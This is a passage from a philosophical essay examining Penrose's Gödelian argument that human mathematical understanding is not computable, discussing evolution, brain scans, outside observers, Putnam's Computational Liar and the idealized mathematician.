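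Penrose limits the question to statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to such a statement, because it is true exactly when a program that searches for a counterexample never stops. Con(e) is another. Let T be a program that prints exactly those statements of this kind that human mathematicians could in principle see to be true. T is the theorem-proving computer that Gödel discussed with Wang.

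Penrose calls the existence of T far-fetched but doesn't claim it is contradictory. Another argument in the same chapter, which starts from the supposition "I am F", does aim at a contradiction. He admits that T sounds much less far-fetched when described differently. If T exists, some equations are absolutely unsolvable problems, and he says that doesn't seem out of the question.

### What we could know about T

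As discussed earlier, Penrose argues that if mathematicians knew which program they used, they would have to believe it sound, and so believe its Gödel sentence. He concludes that mathematicians do not use a program they could know to be sound. Even his critics accept this. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) calls the conclusion correct but no threat to artificial intelligence, since a mechanist can say that we run a sound program and can't tell that it is sound.

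In Penrose's case II, we could understand the program but couldn't know that it was sound or what part it played in our thinking. Chalmers reports that Penrose argues against this case by treating the program as a list of axioms and rules. We must be able to see that each axiom is true, since the program prints only what we can see to be true. We must also be able to see that each rule is valid, because it is hard to believe that mathematics rests on rules mathematicians find dubious. But if the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, everything the program prints is true. We would then know that the program was sound, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

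Reinhardt's theorem-prover is a case II program, so case II involves no contradiction. The machine can prove each axiom in its program. But there are infinitely many of them, because the principle of induction gives one for every formula, and the machine can't prove the single statement that they are all true. Penrose argues that mathematicians don't seem to be like this. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic will usually accept without hesitation that they are consistent. It would be odd if the same person studied T and accepted every part of it, but did not accept it as a whole.

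The remaining possibility is a program too complicated for anyone to understand. Penrose has a short answer to this and a long one. The short answer is that mathematicians grasp the idea of a proof, as they think they do, rather than blindly following unfathomable rules, so their methods ought to be knowable.

This conflates a proof with the process by which a person comes to accept it. A reader can understand every step of a proof without knowing what happens in their brain as they read it. Similarly, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical and even name the rule it breaks, but can't list the mental operations that led to the verdict. T has to match people's verdicts on proofs, and the public standards of proof don't guarantee that a program that does so will be easy to follow.

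### The argument from natural selection

Penrose's long answer is to ask where an unfathomable program could have come from. One possible source is natural selection. The argument goes like this:

1. T gives correct answers to very subtle questions. For example, standard set theory can't prove its own consistency, but Penrose holds that mathematicians can see that it is consistent. So T prints the statement that it is, along with much else that set theory can't prove.
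2. Natural selection favours abilities that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce in the conditions they lived in.
3. Nobody's survival in those conditions depended on the consistency of set theory or on anything like it.
4. So selection can't have shaped a procedure for answering such questions, and a procedure shaped by other needs would be very unlikely to get them all right.
5. What selection favoured was therefore something unspecific, an ability to understand, which people much later applied to mathematics.
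6. This ability is not a program. Understanding appears to be a simple, common-sense quality. If it were a simple program, we could know it, and Gödel's argument would apply.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, made a similar argument much earlier. He thought that natural selection could not explain human mathematical ability. Why Evolution Is True's *Polkie and Beale show that math proves Jebus* (2012) quotes a modern version from the theologian John Polkinghorne and his co-author Nicholas Beale. They argue that survival requires little more than counting and some elementary geometry, and conclude that our ancestors must have been in contact with a realm of mathematical ideas. Penrose's less drastic conclusion is that natural selection could have been the driving force, provided that it favoured understanding and not T.

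Steps 2 to 5 count against a procedure that evolved specifically for advanced mathematics, but few mechanists believe such a procedure exists. Only step 6, which has nothing to do with evolution, rules out the possibility that a general ability to understand is a program.

### Mathematics as a by-product

Most critics of such arguments reply that mathematical skill is a by-product of abilities that were useful for other things. Times Higher Education's *Survival was a numbers game* lists several. People on the savanna needed to judge how far away a predator was, and this kind of spatial reasoning is the basis of geometry. They also had to follow chains of causes to plan a hunt or design a tool, and a proof is a very abstract version of such a chain. A similar account from the Mathematical Association of America begins with throwing. The brain is too slow to correct a fast throw while the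 arm is moving, so it has to prepare the whole sequence of muscle commands beforehand. On this account, the ability to prepare long sequences later served language and mathematics.

Stories about the distant past are hard to test, but there is some evidence about which abilities mathematicians use now. Freiberger (2016), in *No need for words*, describes two candidates, our inborn sense of number and space and our capacity for language. Brain scans of professional mathematicians support the first. Cantlon (2013), in *Math, Monkeys, and the Developing Brain*, also finds some continuity between the rough estimates of quantity that other animals make and sophisticated human mathematics.

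Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, suggests what to expect of a mind with such an origin. His review is a dialogue between Penrose and a robot, which describes the human mind as a weak general reasoner attached to powerful machinery for dealing with the everyday physical world. Such a mind would do well in mathematics that resembles shapes and numbers, but would be slower and less sure with exotic objects, even simple ones, which it could understand only by imperfect analogy. The robot finds this pattern in Penrose.

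Penrose can accept most of this, because he also thinks mathematics is a by-product of a more general ability. He disagrees only about whether that ability is a program. A mechanist therefore still has to explain how a program shaped by hunting and toolmaking could produce correct beliefs about the consistency of set theory.

The explanation may be one general rule, that anyone who accepts some axioms as true should also accept that they are consistent. A program can follow this rule. Starting from set theory, it prints the statement that set theory is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. It needs nothing specific to set theory beyond the axioms, which people learn from books. So answering questions that set theory leaves open doesn't by itself require an extraordinarily sophisticated procedure.

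The hard part is knowing how far to continue. After all the finite repetitions, one can combine the results into a single system and begin again, and the ordinal numbers count these further stages. Turing showed in 1939 that such series can prove every true statement that a computation never stops, as Feferman (1995) recalls in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*. But no mechanical procedure fixed in advance can carry out the process for all the ordinals involved.

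Chalmers suspects that if we rely on a rule we can't verify, we do so at this outer limit and not in everyday mathematics. We might have a reliable method of continuing the series there but be unable to see that it is valid, since seeing this would mean taking one more step than we can. If so, the fact that a mathematician readily accepts the consistency of arithmetic is no evidence against T. T could match her judgments about all the familiar systems, and only its behavior at the outer limit would keep her from recognizing that it is sound. Nobody knows how far human mathematicians could continue the series, or therefore how much evolution would have to account for.

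### What culture adds

Genes may have had to supply even less than the by-product accounts assume. Nunez (2017) disputes the widely accepted view that humans and other animals have evolved a capacity specifically for number and arithmetic. According to Inverse, he thinks such abilities come from culture. Many scientists disagree, citing experiments on babies and on animals, including three-day-old chicks. But nobody thinks people are born with views about set theory. They learn them from teachers and textbooks, which pass on the work of earlier mathematicians.

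Culture also helps to explain why mathematicians are so often right about questions that had no bearing on survival. Many of their results on such questions are reliable because other people have checked them, sometimes for centuries. Heawood, for example, found a flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem.

Penrose could answer that people can be taught only if they can understand what they hear, and that criticism works only if the critics can tell a good argument from a bad one. This is true, but it leads back to step 6, because the ability to learn from others and correct mistakes may itself be a program. If everyone in a community runs a program and their surroundings can be simulated, then one large program can simulate the whole community, including its teaching and criticism.

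### Whether a non-computational ability would evolve

Penrose's alternative to T also needs an evolutionary explanation. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose (1996) expects a future theory of physics to contain processes that no program can simulate. He thinks microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, may let the brain use these processes.

If a program could have planned hunts and made tools just as well, our ancestors gained nothing from an ability that goes beyond programs. Its extra power would have helped only with questions like those about set theory, which by step 3 made no difference to survival. Selection would then have been no more likely to favour Penrose's kind of understanding than to favour T.

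Penrose can avoid this by saying that no program could have supplied even everyday understanding. It would then make sense for selection to have favoured non-computational understanding. But the argument from evolution would have to assume this claim, which is much stronger than the claim that no program matches an idealized mathematician.

### A program nobody could check

Step 6 assumes that a program for understanding would be simple because understanding seems simple. But something can feel simple and still be complicated. Recognizing a friend's face takes no effort, yet nobody could write down how they do it. A program that serves many purposes can also be enormously complicated, so complexity alone could make it opaque, even if it didn't evolve specially for mathematics. Nor would a simple program automatically be vulnerable to Gödel's argument, since Reinhardt's theorem-prover has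 a short program and can't prove that program sound.

Chalmers makes the corresponding objection to Penrose's treatment of case II. Penrose pictures T as axioms and rules that we could go through one by one. But T might simulate a whole brain, taking in a statement and eventually answering yes or no. Chalmers cites connectionist networks, now called artificial neural networks, as an existing kind of program that doesn't divide into axioms and rules of inference.

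Every program that prints theorems and their consequences corresponds to some formal system. That system may be no easier to check than the program, as a method devised by the logician William Craig shows. Each axiom is a sentence the program prints, repeated as many times as the number of the step at which it appears and joined by "and". A sentence that appears at step 500 is therefore written out 500 times. We can test mechanically whether something is an axiom by counting the repetitions and running the program for that many steps.

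These axioms have the same consequences as the program's output, and the only rules needed are those of ordinary logic. But to know that all the axioms are true, you would have to know that the program prints only truths, which is what you hoped to learn by inspecting them. Chalmers notes that one can also put the complexity into the rules, which may then be about as complicated as the brain itself. We would have no reason to call such rules dubious, but we couldn't tell whether they were valid.

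Maudlin (1995) describes such a program in more detail in *Between The Motion And The Act*. It contains a description of every particle in Penrose's brain and the physical laws that determine how the particles' states change. A second program turns a question about a Turing machine into simulated signals in the auditory nerve. A third monitors the simulated signals to the vocal cords, and if they would produce the words "I am unassailably convinced" that the machine will never stop, it prints "does not halt".

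The program answers mathematical questions, but it starts from the state of a brain rather than from axioms, and its rules describe how particles move. Penrose could not judge these rules valid or invalid, because none of them is a rule of inference. The program contains more bits of information than he has neurons, and he could not read it in a lifetime.

This is more than a practical obstacle, because the program's complexity defeats Penrose's method of checking the axioms and rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas answered the worry about complexity by saying that other mathematicians and computers could help him construct a program's Gödel sentence. They could, and an idealized mathematician would need no help. But he would still have to prove that the program is consistent, and reading every line about every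 particle wouldn't be enough to prove it.

Penrose replies that he was aware of the complexity of a brain simulation. This complexity is the main reason he discusses methods that the mathematical community shares, and the process that might give rise to a program, instead of one person's program.

### Building a mathematician

Besides natural selection, Penrose considers AI researchers building T deliberately. He distinguishes top-down programs, which follow a definite procedure known to solve a particular problem, from bottom-up programs, which gradually improve by learning from experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that mathematical thinking uses bottom-up programs, so the Gödel argument, which concerns definite procedures, does not apply to it. Penrose claims that the argument applies to both kinds of program.

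His reason is that the procedures that produce the program must be knowable to researchers, or else, he says, "there would be no point in people actually trying to do AI". He allows that these procedures might include neural networks, random inputs and even a kind of natural selection among robots, and that the resulting program might be almost unimaginably complicated. But one could still write another program that simulates the whole process, including the robots' surroundings, and collects the mathematical statements that the robots mark as beyond doubt. This second program is a formal system that the robots could understand. Penrose argues that if they trust the statements they mark, they must accept that the system is sound, and so accept a Gödel sentence that it can't produce.

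In an imaginary dialogue in the book, a robot mathematician learns how it came into being and follows this reasoning. It concludes that God must have planted a divine algorithm in it through the chance elements in its construction, and goes mad.

Chance is also a problem for Penrose, because two robots built by the same method may turn out differently, and one of them may make a mistake. He proposes simulating every possible robot in every possible environment, and he assumes there are finitely many of these. Errors due to chance would then show up as disagreements with the majority. McDermott objects that a robot might take up mathematics because of a favourite teacher, or make progress only with colleagues, so the simulation would have to include the teachers and colleagues too, and in the end billions of universes. Even finding the mathematicians in such a simulation would be hard, and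 nobody could prove that the majority was always right.

Even without chance, knowing how a program arises isn't enough for Penrose's argument. If you know the complete training method, the data and every random choice, you can write a program that repeats the training and runs the result. In Benacerraf's terms, you then have a transparent name for the machine and can construct its Gödel sentence. But you still have no proof that the machine prints only truths, because training methods don't guarantee this. Penrose has to get that guarantee from the robots' trust in their own conclusions, but Alexander's machine shows that a mind can know its program and always be right without being able to prove the program sound.

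Penrose did not expect bottom-up methods to achieve much, and wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the one in his dialogue. Trained neural networks now converse that fluently and prove new theorems, although nobody designed their inner workings line by line or fully understands them. These networks learn from human mathematics, so they are poor evidence about what selection for life on the savanna could produce. But they show that a search can find a capable program whose builders understand the search much better than the program.

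## Whether observation or another person could reveal the program

Even if nobody can follow a program line by line, there may be evidence of which program it is. Benacerraf's argument rules out only a mathematical proof that you are machine e, and Shapiro pointed out that you could still have very good inductive evidence that you are. You might then know your program from a test, as you know your blood type.

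Chalmers explains that this would be harmless because Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can do with its internal resources, meaning what it can derive unaided, and not what it can learn from external resources such as perception. A consistent e never prints Con(e), but a program that has Con(e) as an extra axiom does. The result of a brain scan similarly gives you a premise that e doesn't contain.

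### A brain scan

Suppose that a scan, together with a good theory of how brains do mathematics, makes you 99% sure that W_e is exactly what you can prove, and that you are also 99% sure that you prove only truths. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 2%, so you should be at least 98% sure that both are right. If both are right, e prints only truths and is therefore consistent. So you should be at least 98% sure of Con(e), even with e written out in digits.

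Being 98% sure of Con(e) doesn't conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because W_e contains only what you can prove. It is also coherent. If e is sound, everything it prints is logically compatible with both Con(e) and its negation, so you can be certain of all your theorems and still divide your confidence between the two as the evidence suggests.

A machine could reason in the same way. *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) makes this point against Lucas and Penrose. If people know that a system is consistent only through evidence short of proof, a machine may have that evidence too, so the knowledge doesn't show that people are more than machines. The "way out" comes from the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked in 1972 whether non-mathematical evidence could establish that a formal system is sound.

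Kreisel would have questioned your confidence that you prove only truths. He called it a sham to justify such confidence by a long record without contradictions. Nobody knows which statistical principles would let us generalize from the theorems we have checked to the whole system. He thought people trust a system like *Principia Mathematica* because they have reflected on what its terms mean. If so, your 99% is a judgment, not a measured frequency, and the 98% for Con(e) is no firmer.

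Your confidence in the scan also depends on judgment. A scanner records a brain that gets tired and makes slips, whereas e prints infinitely many theorems. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, distinguishes the data from the phenomenon that a theory explains. Scientists get from the data to the phenomenon by extending the data beyond what anyone has observed and discarding what they attribute to outside interference. Two laboratories with the same scans might name different programs because one treats a recurring mistake as noise and the other treats it as part of how you reason.

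Kashtan also gives an example of how evidence can support mechanism even when its details are wrong. Descartes held that animals are machines, partly because of physiological theories that were largely incorrect. For example, he explained the heart's movement by a kind of boiling. Kashtan thinks these theories still gave Descartes positive grounds for his view, since they showed that such explanations had a chance of succeeding. Evidence that some program matches you can remain good despite many errors of detail that would undermine evidence for a particular e.

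### When every confident assertion counts

The result changes if your output includes everything you would confidently assert. Let d be a program that prints every sentence you would be at least 95% sure of after weighing all your evidence. Suppose a scan makes you 99% sure that d matches you in this wider sense, and you are also 99% sure that all your confident assertions are true. Then you are at least 98% sure of Con(d), so you assert it, and d prints its own consistency statement.

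By the second incompleteness theorem, d would be inconsistent if it printed all the consequences of what it prints. But you can be confident in each of several statements without being confident in everything they jointly imply. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, you can be 99.9% sure of each ticket that it will lose, yet you know that one will win. If you asserted everything that follows from your confident assertions, you would contradict yourself. A program that doesn't print all the consequences of what it prints can truthfully print its own consistency statement. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that prints only the sentence "program e never prints 0 = 1", which is true.

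The lottery also shows that if you make a great many confident assertions, it would be rash to be 99% sure that all of them are true. So the second theorem alone doesn't prevent you from identifying d.

Which kind of output matters depends on what "your program" means, and McCullough (1995) notes in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* that Penrose's argument leaves this open. If it means your inborn ability to reason, the result of a scan is not part of the output. If it means a snapshot of your brain, including what you have learned so far, the result belongs to the next snapshot but not to the one the scanner took. If it means everything you could ever come to know by reasoning or experience, the output already includes whatever a scan could teach you. Under this last meaning, no resource is external, so Chalmers's distinction doesn't help.

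### What an outsider can know

Another person may be able to know something about you that you can't. McCullough imagines a subject who must answer questions truthfully by pressing a "yes" or "no" button. The experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either answer would be false, so the subject presses neither. The subject knows that the correct answer is "no" but can't convey it.

McCullough then replaces the buttons with probes that read the subject's beliefs and switch on a light marked "yes" or "no". The question is now whether the "no" light will flash. If the subject believes that it won't, the light flashes and the belief is false. Thinking harder doesn't help. But an onlooker who trusts the subject to have only true beliefs can work out that the "no" light will stay dark. The onlooker's belief doesn't make itself false, because it doesn't switch on any light.

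Similarly, someone with stronger axioms than yours may be able to prove that e is sound. We can do this for Reinhardt's theorem-prover, which can't prove its own soundness. An outsider who proves your soundness must be able to prove something you can't, because the limit on you also applies to any machine with the same output.

If you are a human being, the outsider could prove mathematically from the code that e is sound, but not that your brain runs e. That is a physical fact, and she depends on the scan for it as much as you do.

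### When the outsider tells you

If she tells you that e is consistent and you take her word as strong evidence, you are in the same position as after the brain scan. If you instead treat her word as equal to proof and adopt Con(e) as an axiom, you can prove something that e doesn't print, so e no longer matches you, although it did when she told you. She can work out your new program and tell you that it is consistent too, but if you adopt that as an axiom, the new program will also stop matching you.

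The letter would stay correct if it named itself, and she can do something similar with programs. For each number n, let f(n) be a program that prints what you could prove if you accepted a new axiom, "program n prints exactly what I can prove", and knew it to be true. She has your code, so she can write f(n) mechanically. By the recursion theorem, there is an n such that programs n and f(n) print the same sentences. If she announces this n, her description will still be correct after you accept it.

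But suppose you also know that everything you prove is true. Alexander's seven steps derive a contradiction from knowing both this and your program. Believing her has therefore made you inconsistent, which is why program n prints every sentence and you match it. You can avoid this by treating what she says only as evidence or, as Alexander's machine does, by giving up the knowledge that you are always right.

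You might also be given the right program and not understand it. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that either no program simulates human thought or people have a blind spot about what such a program does. The argument allows for human error, unlike Gödel's, which assumes that human reasoning is infallible. The limit also applies to any finite group of people, so a team given software that simulated the whole team would have a blind spot about it too.

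### How hard the outsider's task is

The outsider can't rely on a routine method either. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs' outputs have a property and others' lack it, no mechanical procedure can tell for every program, from its code, whether its output has that property.

Suppose that program e prints exactly what you can prove, and that somebody has a mechanical test for whether a program does this. For any program r, they could write a new program that runs r without printing anything and, if r ever stops, then runs e. The new program prints exactly what you can prove if r stops, and nothing if r runs forever. Testing the new program would therefore show whether r ever stops, but Turing's 1936 work implies that no mechanical procedure can determine this for every program.

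Rice's theorem allows the outsider to succeed with particular programs. For example, logicians have proved that the standard axioms of arithmetic are sound. But if the scanner gives her an unfamiliar program, no mechanical method is guaranteed to determine whether it is sound or whether it prints the same theorems as a program she already understands.

Without a scanner, she has to infer the program from the theorems you produce. As with Benacerraf's black box, any finite number of theorems fits infinitely many programs. Even if she could watch forever, no method of guessing would reliably settle on a correct program, as an argument E. Mark Gold published in 1967 shows. Let T_0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T_1 be T_0 together with the statement that T_0 is consistent, and so on. Let T contain all the theorems of all these systems.

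Suppose the outsider has a method that would eventually settle on a correct program for each of T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. We can show her theorems of T_0 until she guesses a program for T_0. We then add theorems of T_1 until she guesses a program for T_1, and continue in the same way. If we make sure that she eventually sees every theorem of T, she still changes her guess infinitely often and never settles on a program for T.

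Penrose points out in a related dispute that scientists have more evidence than a list of outputs. Maudlin had objected that a person's total output is finite, so some program could produce it whatever the person's nature. Penrose replies that, by this reasoning, we could not infer any physical theory from observation, since our observations of the solar system are also finite. Nobody can directly observe whether the world is deterministic. Physicists test a theory such as Newton's in other ways, and if it passes, they also accept what it implies about determinism.

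Penrose wants to show that we could discover non-computable physics in this way, but a mechanist can use the same method. A well-tested theory of the brain might imply that a certain brain would run e even on problems it is never given. So a scan, interpreted with such a theory, could be much better evidence that the brain runs e than any list of theorems.

### Penrose's "I am F" argument

Penrose has another argument that would make the scan irrelevant. Let F be a formal system, and let "I am F" mean that F captures all your powers of mathematical reasoning. In Chalmers's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

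1. Suppose you know that you are F.
2. You know that you are sound, so you know that F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. Adding a truth to a sound system gives a sound system, so you know that F′ is sound too.
3. You therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove this sentence.
5. But you are now equivalent to F′, because you are F with the added knowledge that you are F.
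6. You can therefore establish something that you can't establish, which is a contradiction.

Chalmers remarks that this would rule out even an empirical discovery that we are F. The argument builds the knowledge that we are F into F′, even if that knowledge came from outside.

If you learned about F from a scan, however, step 5 treats the result as more firmly established than it is. Your 99% confidence that you are F is a well-supported opinion, but F′ takes it as an axiom that you are F. You can conclude only that the Gödel sentence of F′ is very probably true, which is no more contradictory than being 98% sure of Con(e).

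Penrose replies that his argument doesn't need to assume you know that you are F. Suppose F′ is F with "I am F" added as an axiom. You can see that if you are F, then F′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. If F captures everything you can see with certainty, F proves this conditional. F′ then proves its own Gödel sentence, so F′ is unsound and you can't be F. The argument uses no evidence. If it works, you can prove that any program someone shows you isn't yours, and any scan that indicates otherwise must be wrong.

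This is a much stronger conclusion than Benacerraf's, which was only that you can't prove a given program is yours. The stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms of epistemic arithmetic. Reinhardt's theorem-prover satisfies those axioms and proves only truths, so it never proves that its actual program isn't its own. Penrose needs a more general way of stating that one is sound, and Chalmers thinks this leads to paradox whether or not the mind is a machine.

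### Putnam's extension to justified belief

Putnam (1985), in *Reflexive reflections*, challenges the reliance on evidence more directly, by extending Gödel's reasoning from proof to justified belief. As Buechner explains the argument, it starts with a program Q that is supposed to describe all our good reasoning, including reasoning from evidence. Q accepts a sentence on some evidence exactly when that evidence justifies accepting it. By the same substitution that produced G, there is an arithmetical sentence C such that

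C ↔ "Q does not accept C on any evidence".

Putnam calls C the Computational Liar. If some evidence justified accepting C, Q would accept it, and C would be false. Our best reasoning would then lead us to accept a mathematical falsehood. Putnam argues that accepting the negation of C would also commit us to a falsehood. He concludes that we are justified in accepting Q as a description of our reasoning only if we are justified in believing that Q never reaches a verdict on C.

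But if Q never accepts or rejects C, then C is true, because Q never accepts it. Anyone justified in believing that Q is the right description of how we justify our beliefs is therefore justified in believing C. Since Q describes all our justified beliefs, it then accepts C, which makes C false. So if Q is the right description, we can't be justified in believing that it is.

Putnam allows for degrees of confidence by replacing "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5". Suppose that C is true exactly when Q doesn't give C a probability above 50%, and that a scan has made you 99% sure that Q computes your final degrees of confidence. If you end up 70% sure of C and can tell that you are, you should be about 99% sure that Q gives C more than 50%, and so that C is false. If you end up 30% sure of C and can tell that you are, you should be about 99% sure that C is true.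 So no degree of confidence in C is stable. Appealing to the lottery doesn't answer this version of the argument, because this version doesn't combine many separate beliefs.

Justified beliefs are sometimes false, like the guess that li(x) never falls below the number of primes up to x. But C is a worse case, because if you know that Q is your program, you can see that accepting C would make it false.

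Putnam's argument applies only to a program that covers the reasoning by which you identify it. It doesn't apply to the original example, in which e prints only your proofs and your belief about e comes from a scan. Even with Q, the argument with percentages assumes that you can tell how confident you are in C. Someone who couldn't tell whether her confidence was above or below 50% might remain 99% sure of Q without being inconsistent.

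One of Buechner's two main criticisms of Putnam is that arithmetic may be unable to express notions such as evidence and justification. David Kaplan and Richard Montague, whose paradox about knowledge Putnam adapted, had definite axioms for knowledge, but Buechner sees no obvious counterpart for justification. This seems to me only partly right. We can describe any program's output in arithmetic, so we can state in arithmetic that Q accepts C, whatever acceptance involves. But Putnam also needs Q to accept C whenever we are justified in believing that Q is correct, and that depends on the rules for justification.

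Buechner also criticizes the claim that Gödel's limits apply to every method of inquiry. If they did, he argues, we couldn't prove any method consistent. Every method might then be inconsistent, and nobody would be justified in believing anything, including Putnam's conclusion. He infers that some methods aren't subject to these limits and might justify believing that our program is consistent.

I don't think this follows. A method can justify beliefs even if nobody has proved it consistent, as arithmetic did before Gentzen. Buechner answers that we have independent reasons to trust arithmetic, whereas we have no idea what the program for human thought would look like. That is true now, but it might not be after a successful scan. He is more convincing when he asks whether a cognitive scientist who claimed to have found the program would need to be mathematically certain of it, since other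 sciences don't demand such certainty.

### What would settle the question

A variation on Reinhardt's reading of K shows that the scan example is coherent for a program that covers only proofs. K is still read in terms of a formal system that proves only truths. "I have good evidence that φ" is read as "set theory proves φ", on the assumption that set theory also proves only truths. Set theory can prove that Reinhardt's system is sound, and therefore that a particular program prints exactly what the mind can prove. On this reading, the mind has good evidence about which program it is but can't prove it, and all the axioms of epistemic arithmetic are true. Evidence in real life is much less reliable than set theory, but that doesn't make the combination contradictory.

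For a program that also covers reasoning from evidence, we would first need agreed rules for justified belief, as exact as the axioms for K. Most importantly, we would need to decide whether a rational person can always tell how confident she is. If she can, the argument with percentages shows that she can't be nearly certain of such a program, however good the scan is. If she can't, a consistency proof like Carlson's might show that she could have strong evidence for the right program while being unsure of her confidence in C.

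## Whose program: a person, an idealized mathematician or a community

All of this assumes that some definite set of sentences counts as what you can prove. A brain scan doesn't supply that set. The scanned brain will prove only a limited number of theorems before it dies, and someone has to decide which other sentences to include. That decision affects both whether any program matches you and whether you could know that it does.

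### A lifetime's theorems

The simplest choice is to include only the theorems you actually prove. That list is finite, so some program trivially produces it. McDermott points out that, for any given length, some Turing machine also produces exactly the true mathematical statements of that length, because a finite table can hold them all. But nobody could build that machine without already knowing which statements are true.

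Gödel's theorems hardly limit what you could know about a program that prints everything you will ever prove from a finite table. Anyone can prove that it never prints "0 = 1" by reading the table to the end. You couldn't prove that the table contains everything you will ever prove, because that depends on when you stop doing mathematics, which isn't a mathematical question.

A finite person may also be unable to believe that their own arithmetical beliefs are consistent, simply because of how that statement is written. A reader commenting on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* notes that the obvious way of writing it out includes the code number of every belief. A sentence usually has a larger code number than any number it mentions, so this one would have a larger code number than every belief and couldn't be one of them. A more compact notation might avoid this.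 Schwarz had argued that people apparently can't consistently believe their own mathematical beliefs to be consistent. He grants that the argument has a gap but still suspects a real paradox.

To make the second incompleteness theorem apply, we could add to your theorems everything that follows from them, but a single mistake would then put every statement on the list. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, imagines a colleague who asserted decades ago that 91 is prime and then that it isn't. Every statement follows logically from that contradiction, including that 4 is prime, but nobody would judge the colleague's mathematics by that. We therefore have to remove the mistakes before adding the consequences.

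Giving you more time makes the problem worse. Suppose you make random slips at an average rate of one per million theorems. The chance that you have made at least one is about 63% after a million theorems and 99.995% after ten million. With unlimited time and no other improvement, you would almost certainly make a slip.

### The idealized mathematician

The argument therefore needs an idealized mathematician who has unlimited time and memory, makes no mistakes and knows every truth of logic, as the axioms for K require. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten, in *Human-Effective Computability*, add that she never forgets anything and has taken only finitely many steps by any given moment. They argue that if she could complete infinitely many steps, she would differ from us in kind and not just in degree. But for simplicity they also assume that she knows all the consequences of her axioms at every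 moment. There are infinitely many of these, so she already seems to differ from us in kind.

Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, doubts that one can give a human being unlimited time without changing anything else, because mortality may be an essential part of the program of any human machine. He also thinks that even an immortal Archimedes, whose culture had no number zero, might never have discovered Gödel's theorems if he were cut off from other mathematicians.

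A printout made from a complete scan of your brain would give the program of a finite creature who makes mistakes. You would still need to work out which idealized output, if any, that program determines.

A pocket calculator raises the same question on a small scale. If you enter 60,000,000 + 60,000,000 on one with eight digits, it shows an error message. Its circuits fit the description of an adding device that has run out of room, but also that of a device that adds small numbers and rejects large ones. We call it an adding device because we know what its makers wanted, and if we gave it more digits, we would make it add larger numbers. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people who add.

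Nobody wrote a specification for your brain, so anyone simulating it for a billion years would have to decide how to connect the extra memory, whether boredom is a defect, and which of your habits of reasoning are errors. Two teams might decide differently, as the two laboratories did about what was noise. Each might then find a program that matches its own idealized version of you, and the scan wouldn't show which team was right.

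### Where to stop idealizing

Stewart Shapiro's *Idealization, Mechanism, and Knowability* (2016) makes this a general objection. According to Raatikainen, Shapiro holds that every systematic discussion of mechanism and Gödel's theorems must idealize to some extent, but that probably no notion of idealized knowability is sharp and stable enough to support an argument against mechanism.

In the same volume, Timothy Williamson gives one reason to expect instability. He argues, in Raatikainen's summary, that once we start to extend what people can prove, there is no principled place to stop, and every mathematical truth is provable in principle. If he is right, no program matches the idealized mathematician, since no program prints all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. With no idealization, a table of your actual outputs matches you. So mechanism can be true or false depending on how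 far we idealize, and the facts about your brain don't determine how far we should.

Koellner has similar doubts, although he has proved more than most about the idealized mind. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, he says that he is skeptical of the terms of the debate and compares joining it to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and then reasons perfectly well. He says he will give his reasons at the end of the sequel. Avron counts that sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018), among the convincing criticisms of the idealization, and quotes Koellner's remark there that justification and evidence in mathematics "come in degrees".

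Avron sorts these degrees mainly by how much a proof uses infinity. The strictest standard, which David Hilbert favoured, allows no infinite objects. Predicative mathematics allows collections that can always grow but are never complete. Standard set theory treats infinite collections as finished objects, and some set theorists add axioms about much larger ones.

The differences also affect statements about ordinary computations. Suppose a theory containing basic arithmetic proves that a program never stops. If the program did stop, the theory could prove this too, step by step, and would contradict itself. The proof therefore makes the statement only as certain as the theory's consistency. People who trust different theories will disagree about which statements of this kind they can prove.

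Shapiro says that set theory can't contain all our unassailable arithmetical knowledge, because we presumably know that its Gödel sentence is true. Avron objects that knowing is not the same as demonstrating. He is as sure that set theory is consistent as he is that the sun will rise tomorrow, since a century of intensive use would have exposed a contradiction, but he can't prove it. So in his view, Gödel's argument doesn't show that we can prove more than set theory can.

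Degrees of certainty also allow some self-knowledge. Suppose you regard only predicative mathematics as absolutely certain, as Avron does, and one of the formal systems Solomon Feferman developed for it captures everything you can prove to that standard. If you also accept set theory, with slightly less confidence, you could use it to prove that this system is sound. You could then know which program prints everything you are absolutely certain of, without being absolutely certain that it does.

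### Mathematicians as a community

Penrose considers mathematicians as a group, hoping to avoid the peculiarities of any one person. He argues that they agree in principle about what has been established, and that an error-free argument that convinces one of them will convince another who has fully grasped it. In 1989 he inferred that all their different methods of judging mathematical truth are equivalent to a single formal system. On this view, individual mistakes don't matter because mathematicians can correct them by their own standards.

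McDermott replies that all nations want world peace in principle, but that in practice mathematicians quarrel in print over whether a step is obvious, and most published proofs are never read that carefully. His main example is Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof helped Kempe become a Fellow of the Royal Society, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Charlesworth quotes.

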